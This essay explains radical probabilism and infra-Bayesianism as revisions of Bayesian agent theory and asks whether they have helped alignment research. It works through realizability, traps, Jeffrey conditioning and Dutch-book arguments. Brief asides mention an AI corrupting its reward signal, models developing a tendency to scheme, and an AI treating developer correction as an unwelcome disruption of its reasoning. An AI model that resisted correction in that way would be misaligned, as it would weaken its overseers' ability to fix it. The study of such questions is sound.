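# Have radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism paid off for alignment research?

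## How a Bayesian agent learns and where its assumptions fail

Radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism are two revisions of the Bayesian theory of rational belief and choice. In that theory, an agent holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected result. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have long used this as their standard model of a rational agent. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, use it as a first approximation of how a very capable AI would reason. The theory's guarantees depend on assumptions that no agent inside the real world can meet, and each revision drops a different one.

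### The standard agent

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents which act, observe the result and adjust. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, describes it with a bird in front of three levers. At each step the bird presses a lever (the action) and sees either seeds fall out or nothing happen (the observation). The history is the record of actions and observations so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. A loss function scores each step, say 0 for seeds and 1 for nothing. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later steps, so that the total loss stays finite even if the agent acts forever. The closer γ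 is to 1, the more later losses count.

The bird does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it can consider, and a prior, the probabilities it gives them before seeing any evidence. When the bird observes e, it conditions on e, which means it treats e as certain and revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule.

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

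Suppose the bird thinks it equally likely that a new lever gives a reward three times in four or one time in four. One reward raises the probability of the three-in-four hypothesis from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second raises it to 9/10.

A Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest expected loss, averaged over the agent's hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the bird must choose between the new lever and a familiar one that gives a reward 55% of the time. The familiar lever is better for the next step alone, because the new one gives a reward only 50% of the time on average. A bird with a long life ahead should still try the new lever first. Trying it lowers the chance of a reward by five percentage points on one step, but if the lever turns out to be generous, the bird's chance is twenty points higher on every later step. The theory therefore accounts for exploration without an extra rule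 for curiosity.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that follows this recipe. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Under its starting weights, called the Solomonoff prior, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so shorter explanations start with more weight. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a reference point. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written by two researchers then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it as the clearest example of an agent that stands outside the world it reasons about.

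### Realizability, regret and traps

Much depends on whether the true environment is in the hypothesis class at all. The assumption that it is there, with some prior probability above zero, goes by the name of realizability. Game theorists say that the prior has a grain of truth. If μ* is the true environment, the condition is

P(μ*) > 0.

An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives the true environment μ* any probability above zero, however small. If such an agent keeps to one policy, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that it will eventually predict its observations about as well as if it had known μ* from the start. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) adds that the agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under policies it never followed.

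Even without realizability, a Bayesian agent's forecasts can be only a limited amount worse in total than those of any hypothesis it considers. Demski and Garrabrant explain this by treating each hypothesis as an expert whom the agent trusts in proportion to its current probability. Under logarithmic loss, which penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens, the agent's total loss never exceeds expert h's by more than log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the agent's initial probability for h. For an expert that starts with one chance in a million, that limit is about 20 bits, however long the agent runs. But all the experts the agent considers may be poor. In that case, Demski and Garrabrant note, the agent's probabilities can oscillate forever, its stated confidence may not match its success rate, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities can be far off, and it can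 misidentify causes. The guarantee also covers only forecasts, and the optimality results they knew of for AIXI's actions all assumed realizability.

To judge actions, learning theorists compare the agent with the policy that would have been best had it known the environment. Write L(π, μ) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret of π in μ is

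R(π, μ) = L(π, μ) − min L(π′, μ),

where the minimum runs over all policies π′. For a game of T rounds with no discounting, theorists usually add up the shortfall over all the rounds and ask that the sum grow more slowly than T. If it grows like the square root of T, for example, then 10,000 rounds cost the agent on the order of 100 units, or a hundredth of a unit per round, and the cost per round keeps falling.

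A hypothesis class H is learnable if one learning rule drives regret to zero whichever member of H is true, provided the agent has enough time to explore. With discounting, more time means a γ closer to 1. So H is learnable if there is a policy π(γ) for each γ such that

R(π(γ), μ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every μ in H.

Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, actions whose bad consequences nobody can undo. In symbols, an action is a trap in μ if there is some c > 0 such that

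R(π, μ) ≥ c

for every policy π that takes the action, however close γ comes to 1. Gelb borrows an example from Hutter. In one environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven, with a loss of 0 at every later step, and going right leads to hell, with a loss of 1 at every later step. In a second environment the directions are the other way round. An agent that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The two add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2, and patience cannot help because the first move settles everything. If the agent gives the first environment a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, the Bayes-optimal policy is to go right and accept a 40% chance of hell. The observation that would have warned it arrives one step too late.

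The world is full of traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from, most obviously death. An AI system that corrupts its own reward signal or injures the people it works for may also do irreversible harm. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, observes that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when traps are possible. Most theorems in both theories assume there are no traps, and the dispute between them is about realizability.

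### A forecast that never settles

Gelb gives an example of a failure that anyone can check by hand. An agent watches a coin and assumes that the tosses are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely at the start. Conditioning then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the coin instead strictly alternates between heads and tails, none of the agent's hypotheses is true, but the forecast still converges to 1/2, the best forecast that any fixed bias can give.

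Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Run just ended | Heads so far | Tosses so far | Forecast of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 6/9 = 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 6/17 = 0.353 | 16 heads |
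| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 22/33 = 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 22/65 = 0.338 | 64 heads |
| 64 heads | 85 | 127 | 86/129 = 0.667 | 128 tails |
| 128 tails | 85 | 255 | 86/257 = 0.335 | 256 heads |

The agent's forecast for heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads. At the end of every run of tails it is slightly above 1/3, and it gets closer to 1/3 each time. The forecast keeps swinging between these values forever, so whenever a run ends, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the face that won't appear at all in the next run. It then takes about a third of that run to favour the right face, and this delay grows as the runs get longer. Over the first ten runs, which make 1,023 tosses, the forecast favours the wrong face 341 times, while someone who expected each toss to repeat the last would be wrong nine times.

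More data will not fix this agent's predictions, because each new run is longer than all the earlier runs combined. The agent has not broken any Bayesian rule. Over those 1,023 tosses, its logarithmic loss is at most 10 bits worse than that of the best fixed-bias coin. This kind of guarantee holds even without realizability, but it is of little use here because no fixed-bias coin describes the sequence well.

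The obvious fix is to add a hypothesis about doubling runs to the prior. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) presents this exchange as a dialogue, using runs that grow by powers of five. The orthodox speaker proposes patching the prior, and the critic replies that he can keep inventing sequences as long as his opponent can keep patching. Demski is not sure who would win. There is also a separate reason to think that a real-world agent's prior will always leave out the true hypothesis.

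### Why the true world is not among the hypotheses

Unlike a coin, the world contains the agent that forecasts it. An exact model of the world would therefore include an exact model of the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. Gelb states the same limit in terms of computation and calls it irreflexivity: an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. A bigger computer would not remove the limit, because it would also be part of the world. The concern also appears outside alignment research. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, studies agents that are constrained by being part of their environment, whatever their capacity.

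Other agents make things worse, because they respond to what the agent is likely to do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system's habits. In the extreme case, the assumption of realizability contradicts itself. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each predicted the other perfectly, each would play the move that beats the other's, which is impossible because two moves can't beat each other.

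Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the general problem using two players, Alice and Bob. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes it belongs to some class H and wants low regret against every strategy in H. A strategy that achieves this may not belong to H. If Alice's does, Bob's has to lie outside H, so Alice faces an opponent she had ruled out. Enlarging H to include Bob's strategy does not obviously help, because doing well against a larger class requires a different strategy. Solving this would require a class that contains the best agents for that same class, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as a fixed point. Finding such a class is known as the grain of truth problem.

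Researchers have made progress on this problem. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and that answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can hold exact hypotheses about one another, but they need unlimited computing power and must all use the same oracle. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, regards sharing an oracle as effectively central coordination of the agents' design. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reduces the computing power the construction needs. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the answer by successive guesses, without ever knowing that it has reached it.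 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts the problem as solved for Bayesian agents that model themselves separately from their environment. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still called the search for a general and natural class open. None of these solutions describes an agent that could run on a real machine.

One reader of Gelb's article doubted that irreflexivity matters as much as this suggests. Imagine that an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them), and that the agent has two hypotheses. Either the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or it is the size of the largest group with no joins. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large graphs. Yet the agent can find out which hypothesis is true with one query, by asking about a graph of n points with every pair joined,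 for which the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. So an agent can learn that a hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. The reply was that such cases are contrived. A useful class of hypotheses would have to be possible for a programmer to write down, feasible to learn, and broad enough to include an exact description of the universe, and it is very hard to believe that any class is all three. The objection weakens the claim that an agent can never learn anything more complex than itself, but it gives no reason to expect the agent's hypotheses to include one that describes the whole world.

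An agent can do well with hypotheses that are only roughly right, as the alternating coin showed. Learning theorists typically handle this with an agnostic guarantee, under which the learner does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, whatever the truth is. The theory of such guarantees is well developed for forecasting and classification. Alignment researchers most want guarantees for agents whose actions change what happens next, but Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, found far fewer results for these agents, and Kosoy and Pathak add that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an infeasible amount of data.

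### What each framework gives up

Radical probabilism drops the rule that beliefs change only by conditioning on evidence learned for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed the view, held that a glimpse of a cloth in dim light can leave someone 80% confident that it is red without making any proposition certain. Abram Demski revived the idea for alignment in August 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. His reason was that an agent with limited computing power can change its mind by thinking longer, with no new observation to condition on. Infra-Bayesianism keeps observations certain but drops the requirement that every hypothesis describe the environment completely. A hypothesis may specify only that every second bit is 0, and the agent then prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Such a partial description can be true of a world too complex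 for the agent to describe in full. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) presented the framework on the same forum, also in August 2020. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote them up and filled out the proofs.

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she set out in 2018 and restated in 2023. The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of learning agents that would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture that it is. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password, but does narrow the question to whether the assumptions hold in practice. The agenda starts from AIXI and lists its problems, including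 non-realizability, its unlimited computing power, its lack of guarantees for the particular environment it is in, and its inability to care about anything it does not directly observe. Demski's post had the more modest aim of explaining how rational belief can change in ways that Bayes' rule does not cover.

### Four tests of a payoff

People often use different standards to judge whether such work has paid off. Kosoy would start from plausible assumptions, build a theory, and count it as evidence of being on the right track if the theory is rich, connects with other bodies of knowledge, explains things or is useful in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants more immediate results. It wants a theory of training to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, and to provide ways to intervene during training. Four tests cover the range between these two standards.

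1. Definitions that others use. Researchers outside the founding group should find that the framework's terms help them to state problems of their own. A framework can pass this test long before anyone proves much with it.
2. Theorems not available otherwise. The results should go beyond what classical probability, game theory and existing learning theory already provide. A known result in new notation does not count.
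3. An alignment proposal with a proof behind it. There should be a description of an AI design, together with a theorem that under stated assumptions a system of that design would act as its users want. The assumptions should be ones that somebody could check.
4. An effect on how developers train or assess AI systems. Some training method, evaluation or decision about a real system should have come out differently because of the framework.

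## The case for radical probabilism

Richard Jeffrey seems to have begun working out radical probabilism in his doctoral dissertation in the 1950s, long before anyone connected it with AI. He wanted a theory of rational belief without unjustified assumptions. *Radical Probabilism* lists the assumptions of the orthodox view, which Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism. On this view, an agent's beliefs change over time, and at any one moment they obey the laws of probability. They change only because of observations, the agent is certain of whatever it has observed, and observing a proposition leaves every probability conditional on that proposition unchanged. Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and dropped the rest. In their place he required only that no bookmaker be able to sell the agent a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss.

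### Evidence that makes nothing certain

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey gives two conditions that together make conditioning on a proposition E the right update. The agent must have become certain of E, and the agent's probabilities conditional on E must not have changed. The second condition, called rigidity, means that Q(H | E) = P(H | E) for every proposition H, where P is the agent's old probability function and Q the new one.

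One of Jeffrey's examples shows that being certain of a proposition is not enough to justify conditioning on it. Someone draws a jelly bean from a bag in which half the green beans are lime and half are mint. He sees that the bean is green, and conditioning on "green" gives mint a probability of 1/2. But he has also seen the exact shade, and he knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so his probability for mint should be 2/3. If a reliable informant had told him only that the bean was green, conditioning on "green" would have given the right answer. An orthodox Bayesian would say that he should have conditioned on the shade, but for that he would have needed a proposition for that shade in his model before he looked.

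Jeffrey's best-known example also drops the assumption of certainty. A trader looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, but it could be blue, and there is a small chance it is violet. The colour matters because violet cloth is more likely to sell the next day.

| | Green | Blue | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the look | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability after the look | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
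| Probability of a sale, given the colour | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Jeffrey conditioning carries this change over to the trader's other beliefs. Let E₁ to Eₙ be a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. For any proposition H,

Q(H) = P(H | E₁) · Q(E₁) + … + P(H | Eₙ) · Q(Eₙ).

Before the trader looks, her probability of a sale is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.42. She has changed her mind about the sale without becoming certain of anything. If one of the new probabilities were 1, the formula would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

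An obvious objection is that the trader must be certain of something, if only of her own experience. Demski puts this to an imaginary Jeffrey, who asks which certain proposition could explain her exact degree of confidence. Her retina processes light before it sends any signal, the optic nerve is noisy, and the brain's visual areas process the signal again. A reader of the post suggested that a program could be certain only that it had received a message reporting A, and could then estimate how likely such a message is when A is false. Demski answered that the program's model would then have to cover everything that can go wrong between the world and the message, which brings back the assumption of realizability. He also granted that he had not seen Jeffrey show how to do without a boundary where signals become evidence. A digital camera outputs definite numbers, so noisy perception by itself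 is a weak reason to base an AI system on radical probabilism.

### Virtual evidence

Jeffrey conditioning takes the new colour probabilities as given. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, preferred to record how strongly an experience favours each possibility over the others, which is called virtual evidence. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by a likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods do not come from any event in the agent's model, and only their ratios matter. In the cloth example, dividing each new probability by the old one gives likelihoods in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3 for green, blue and violet.

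The two methods agree for the trader because the ratio came from her own probabilities, but they give different results when a colleague uses her glimpse. Suppose he has just checked the stockroom and gives green 0.1, blue 0.1 and violet 0.8. If he adopts her final colour probabilities and applies Jeffrey conditioning, he discards what he learned in the stockroom and puts the chance of a sale at 0.42. If he uses virtual evidence, applying her ratio to his own probabilities, he gets 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24 for the colours and about 0.50 for a sale. The results differ because virtual evidence specifies how far the glimpse shifts the colour probabilities, rather than their final values as in Jeffrey conditioning.

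This also explains why the order of updates matters for one method but not the other. Demski starts with two correlated propositions, A and B, each with a probability of 50%.

| | Both true | Only B true | Only A true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Jeffrey conditioning: B to 60% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| … and then A to 60% | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
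| Jeffrey conditioning: A to 60%, then B to 60% | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Virtual evidence of 3 : 2 for each, in either order | 42.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

Raising B to 60% also raises A to 52%, so A then needs a smaller update to reach 60%, and that update raises B above 60%. Virtual evidence avoids this dependence on order because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

According to Demski, Jeffrey saw this dependence on order as a fault. The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks the worry comes from confusing an experience with its effect. For example, a teacher finds an unsigned essay in familiar handwriting and is 90% sure which student wrote it. He then hears a message in which the student doubts that he will finish on time, and his confidence drops to 30%. Had he heard the message first, he might have gone down to 10% and then up to 30% on finding the essay. Changing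 the order changes the probability he reaches after each experience, because the effect of an experience depends on what he already knows. Bradley's reply saves Jeffrey conditioning from inconsistency. But it also means that the new probabilities used as input to the rule already combine the new evidence with everything the agent believed before, and the rule gives no help in combining them.

Virtual evidence is therefore the more useful method for pooling opinions. In Demski's example, the owner of an ancient artefact wonders whether it came from aliens. A metallurgist reports that her test results are four times as likely if the object is terrestrial as if it is alien. An anthropologist judges its style half as likely if it is terrestrial. Together they favour a terrestrial origin by 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1. If the owner started at 3 to 1 in favour, he ends at 6 to 1. He doesn't need to understand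 either expert's work, but he does need to believe that their judgments are independent of each other and of what he already knew. Demski concedes that the meaning of "independent" is unclear here, because independence is usually defined within a probability model and virtual evidence is outside that model.

A percentage alone does not show whether to use Jeffrey conditioning or Pearl's method of virtual evidence. In an example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), an agent thinks an object is red, blue or green with probability 1/5 each, and yellow with probability 2/5. A glimpse then gives 0.7 for "green or blue" and 0.3 for "red or yellow". If 0.7 is the agent's considered final opinion, Jeffrey conditioning gives green a probability of 35%. If 0.7 and 0.3 measure only the strength of the glimpse, virtual evidence gives green about 30%. The paper describes Jeffrey's rule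 as a correction to a new state of affairs and Pearl's as an improvement on the old one. Chan and Darwiche analysed both methods within one framework in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (2003). However, *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) still found that most earlier researchers were reluctant to say when each is appropriate.

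One reader of Demski's post thought that virtual evidence usually adds nothing to ordinary Bayesian updating, and used Pearl's own example of a burglar alarm. A neighbour telephones to say that the alarm is ringing, and Pearl treats the call as virtual evidence about the alarm. The reader pointed out that the call is itself an event, and that conditioning on it gives exactly the same probability of a burglary. The only advantage of Pearl's method is that it needs just the ratio of two likelihoods, while ordinary conditioning needs both values. Demski replied that his real concern was with cases where there is no such event to condition on beforehand, and that his everyday examples were only illustrations. The reader accepted this but kept his criticism of the examples. That seems right, because where somebody could model the source of the evidence, virtual evidence is a convenient shorthand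 for conditioning.

### Discovering that the light was red

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has objected that Jeffrey conditioning cannot handle evidence that turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a bean has an even chance of being red, and there is a 10% chance, independent of the bean's colour, that the room has red-tinted lighting. The bean looks red, so an observer raises his probability for "red" to 87%. He then learns that the lighting is tinted. He should go back to 50%, since any pale bean would look red in that light. But if he applied Jeffrey conditioning to the partition "red" and "not red", rigidity kept the lighting independent of the bean's colour, so learning about the lighting leaves him at 87%.

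*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* answers that the observer chose the wrong partition. A finer one would have four cells: red beans in white light, red beans in tinted light, other beans in white light and other beans in tinted light. Suppose a non-red bean in white light is 20 times less likely to look red than a bean in any other cell. The observer's confidence that the bean is red then rises to 87% when he looks and returns to 50% when he learns that the light is tinted. The same essay admits that the colours alone are therefore too coarse a partition for Jeffrey's own example of a cloth in dim light. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) defends the rule differently, by arguing that a single update on a chosen proposition does not require rigidity across the agent's whole set of beliefs. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek agrees with Weisberg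 that Jeffrey conditioning leaves too little room for background beliefs and later discoveries, and proposes a replacement.

The finer partition works, but somebody has to list in advance the ways in which the experience could mislead. That list is close to the model of the senses that the orthodox Bayesian wanted in the first place. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) likewise finds that if an agent's model leaves out how its observations come about, Jeffrey conditioning is appropriate in few non-trivial situations, although it can work when every observation concerns the same partition. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive rules for belief from the aim of being as accurate as possible, and find that Jeffrey conditioning violates that aim unless rigidity holds.

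Jeffrey could accept most of this, because he saw Jeffrey conditioning as only one of many ways a rational agent may change its beliefs. The rule also excludes very little, since on a fine enough partition any change of belief counts as Jeffrey conditioning unless it raises a probability from zero. So the substantive constraints in radical probabilism have to come from betting.

### What the betting argument establishes

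According to a well-known argument, an agent that does not condition will lose money. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that the barometer will fall tonight, and a 60% chance of rain tomorrow if it does. But if the agent sees the barometer fall, it will give rain only a 50% chance. A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent two tickets today.

- For 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The bookmaker refunds the price if the barometer does not fall.
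- For 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls.

The agent considers both prices fair. If the barometer stays up, the agent gets back the 60 cents it paid for the rain ticket and loses the 5 cents it paid for the barometer ticket. If the barometer falls, the agent gains 5 cents on the barometer ticket, but it now values the rain ticket at 50 cents, so it sells it back at that price and loses 10 cents. Either way, it loses 5 cents overall. An agent that conditions would still value the rain ticket at 60 cents, and the bookmaker would have no sure profit.

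For this to work, the bookmaker has to know which way the agent will depart from its conditional probability. If the agent were as likely to go to 70% as to 50%, he could end up buying back for 70 cents a ticket he had sold for 60. He also needs a proposition that both sides can name today and will be certain about tomorrow, because the refund depends on it. He could write the ticket on a falling barometer but not on the look of a cloth by candlelight, because the agent has no proposition today that describes the look it will see. According to *Radical Probabilism*, the argument therefore shows only that an agent should condition if it knows how it will update and its evidence will be certain. If the evidence will be uncertain, the argument supports rigidity and therefore Jeffrey conditioning. It doesn't show that an agent who doesn't know how it will update must do either.

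One constraint applies even to that agent. Its probability for X today must equal the probability that it expects, on average, to have later. For any later time m,

Pₙ(X) = Eₙ[Pₘ(X)],

where Eₙ is the average according to the agent's beliefs at time n. Suppose an agent gives X 60% today but expects its probability tomorrow to average 50%. A bookmaker sells it, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if X is true. He also buys from it, for 50 cents, a promise to pay him tomorrow whatever price it then puts on the X ticket. When tomorrow comes, he collects that sum and uses it to buy the X ticket back. The two payments cancel, and the agent has lost 10 cents whatever it now believes. The bookmaker needed to know only the agent's beliefs today, including its expectation about itself.

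For the trader, this means her probability of 0.56 for a sale must be the average of the probabilities she might hold after looking. If she thinks there is an even chance of a greenish look that would lower her probability to 0.42, the other possible looks must raise it to 0.70 on average, though she doesn't need to list them. Demski adds that an agent should not expect to depart from its conditional probabilities on average either, but he warns that the exact conditions depend on how one formalizes the theory.

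### Agents that cannot predict their own conclusions

The orthodox speaker in Demski's dialogue objects that an AI system is a program that follows a formula, and anyone can predict a formula, so its updates had better be rigid after all. Demski answers that an AI system can know its own code and still not know what the code will output until it has run. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things the agent already knows. An agent that applies a quick test to a large number may become very confident that the number is prime, but it could not have predicted how confident it would become.

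Demski admits that he would have little interest in radical probabilism without this motivation, and he is amazed that Jeffrey arrived at the view without it. Jeffrey's theory leaves open where the updates come from. Logical induction, a method from 2016, provides a procedure for making them on mathematical questions.

A reader of the post then asked which bookmakers count, because if any program may bet, one much bigger than the agent could work out what kind of agent it faces and exploit that agent. Demski answered that in logical induction, only bookmakers with reasonably fast strategies count, and the agent fails if one of them can make unlimited money. When logical uncertainty is not at issue, he said, the bookmaker must be sure of a profit and may know the agent's present beliefs, but not its future beliefs or how the bets will turn out. Demski conceded that ruling out knowledge of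 future beliefs makes little sense when they can be computed from present ones, as they can for any program.

His answers limit the guarantee more than they rebut the objection. A bookmaker who can simulate an agent's thinking can buy bets from it before its confidence rises and sell them back afterwards. An ideal Bayesian cannot be exploited this way, because it has already drawn every conclusion that its beliefs imply and only new evidence can change them. No real machine can do that, so a Bayesian program that is unsure whether a number is prime also loses to a bookmaker who finishes the calculation sooner. The objection therefore does not favor conditioning for any agent that could exist, but it does show that the theory offers no protection against opponents with far more computing power.

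The choice of bookmakers also determines which other requirements on beliefs follow. Demski argues that a rational agent's beliefs must eventually settle. For example, an agent might consider only two hypotheses about a coin that is in fact fair, one that the chance of heads is 1/3 and the other that it is 2/3. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent returns to even odds between the hypotheses, and the next toss moves its probability for one to 2/3 and for the other to 1/3. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often. A bookmaker can buy bets on a hypothesis when the agent rates it low and sell them back when the agent rates it high, profiting on every swing.

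A similar bookmaker exploits bad calibration. If events to which the agent gives 80% happen 90% of the time, he bets on them at 85 to 15 and profits in the long run. But he might lose for a while, and the bookmaker who bets on swings could be left with a losing bet if the swings stopped. Neither is guaranteed a profit, so these arguments work only under the looser rules of logical induction. Demski pointed to a different proof that beliefs settle under the stricter rules, but he had not worked through its details. These results would be a real improvement over conditioning, which guarantees neither settled beliefs nor calibration without realizability.

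### When an agent should trust its future self

The expectation constraint can't apply to every future belief. Suppose a woman knows that a drug will leave her 90% confident that she can fly. The formula requires her to be 90% confident already. If she stays near zero, a bookmaker can take her money by the method above, even though the drug will replace a correct belief with a false one.

Demski uses a similar example, a psychedelic pill that rewrites a person's beliefs. He argues that a radical probabilist trusts the next output of a reasoning process it regards as sound, not whatever it happens to believe next, and the pill interrupts that process. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski replied that it did not, and that he was describing what he took to be their sensible interpretation. An agent therefore cannot work out from the bets which of its future selves deserve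 trust, and it must judge this before it can apply the constraint.

There is also a stronger version, which says that an agent who learned its own future probability for X would adopt it at once:

Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) = y) = y.

This holds in a formal theory by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, as long as the agent assigns a nonzero chance to its future probability being y. The developers of logical induction found cases in which the condition is undesirable and replaced it with a slightly weaker one. The condition also doesn't require two rational agents to trust each other, since each may trust its own line of thought and regard a switch to the other's as a disruption.

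### Utility without complete worlds

Demski extended the same approach from beliefs to values. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent's preferences are represented by a utility function that assigns a number to each world, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. An agent that cares about beauty or consciousness would then need a utility function that can identify them in an arrangement of particles.

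The theory of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoids this by attaching utility to propositions. An agent can value "the cloth is violet" without having a value for any complete world in which the cloth is violet. Complete worlds need not even exist in the theory, since it may always be possible to add more detail to a description. The values have to fit together with the probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true,

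U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the trader earns $100 from a sale and nothing otherwise. "The cloth is green" is worth $40 to her and "the cloth is violet" is worth $80. Before she looks at the cloth, "green or violet" is worth (0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 80) / 0.7, or about $63. Afterwards it is worth about $43, because green now has nearly all of its probability. She revises her values along with her beliefs, without consulting a table of worlds.

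Demski's test case is a button that is worth 10 if pressed on any day and −10 if never pressed. No program can compute this utility from a complete history, because if the history shows no press, the program keeps searching forever. An agent that works with propositions needs only a probability that it will ever press. Suppose it starts by assigning probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. The agent can compute each of these figures, and it would do best to press at once.

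A reviewer on the forum agreed that agents need some way to value high-level things, but thought Demski had not shown that this theory provides one. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and then prove something about agents that follow it. The reviewer also showed that the computational advantage is not general. If a program is chosen at random at the start and the agent presses the button when it halts, anyone can simulate the agent day by day. But no algorithm can compute the probability that the agent ever presses, because that is the probability that a random program halts. Demski's button example works because he chose convenient probabilities. His point about high-level concepts doesn't depend on the example, but it remains a proposal about the form values take, with no method yet for learning them.

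### What supporters say alignment gains

Supporters hope first for a theory of agents that keep thinking. The standard theory describes an agent that has already drawn every conclusion from its evidence, so it cannot describe one that reconsiders a plan, or its own values, after further reflection. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski suggests that an agent's values rest on its trust in the reasoning that refines them, rather than on a fixed function. People similarly expect to reach better views by doing philosophy, but can't specify which changes of mind would count as progress and which as corruption. Demski says that this has implications for alignment but does not spell them out. One obvious case is correction by developers, which the theory allows an AI system to treat either as a continuation of its own reasoning or as something like the pill.

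The other hope concerns human feedback. Demski sees no reason for designers to restrict an agent's feedback to sensory data. In the discussion under his post, he argues that a teacher could supply virtual evidence about any proposition, including abstract ones about how to think. Suppose a system gives a plan a 70% chance of being acceptable, and a reviewer rejects it. If the system treats the verdict as certain, the probability falls to zero and no later conditioning can raise it. If it instead treats the rejection as virtual evidence of 4 to 1 against the plan, the probability falls to 37%, and an equally reliable reviewer who approved the plan would bring it back to 70%.

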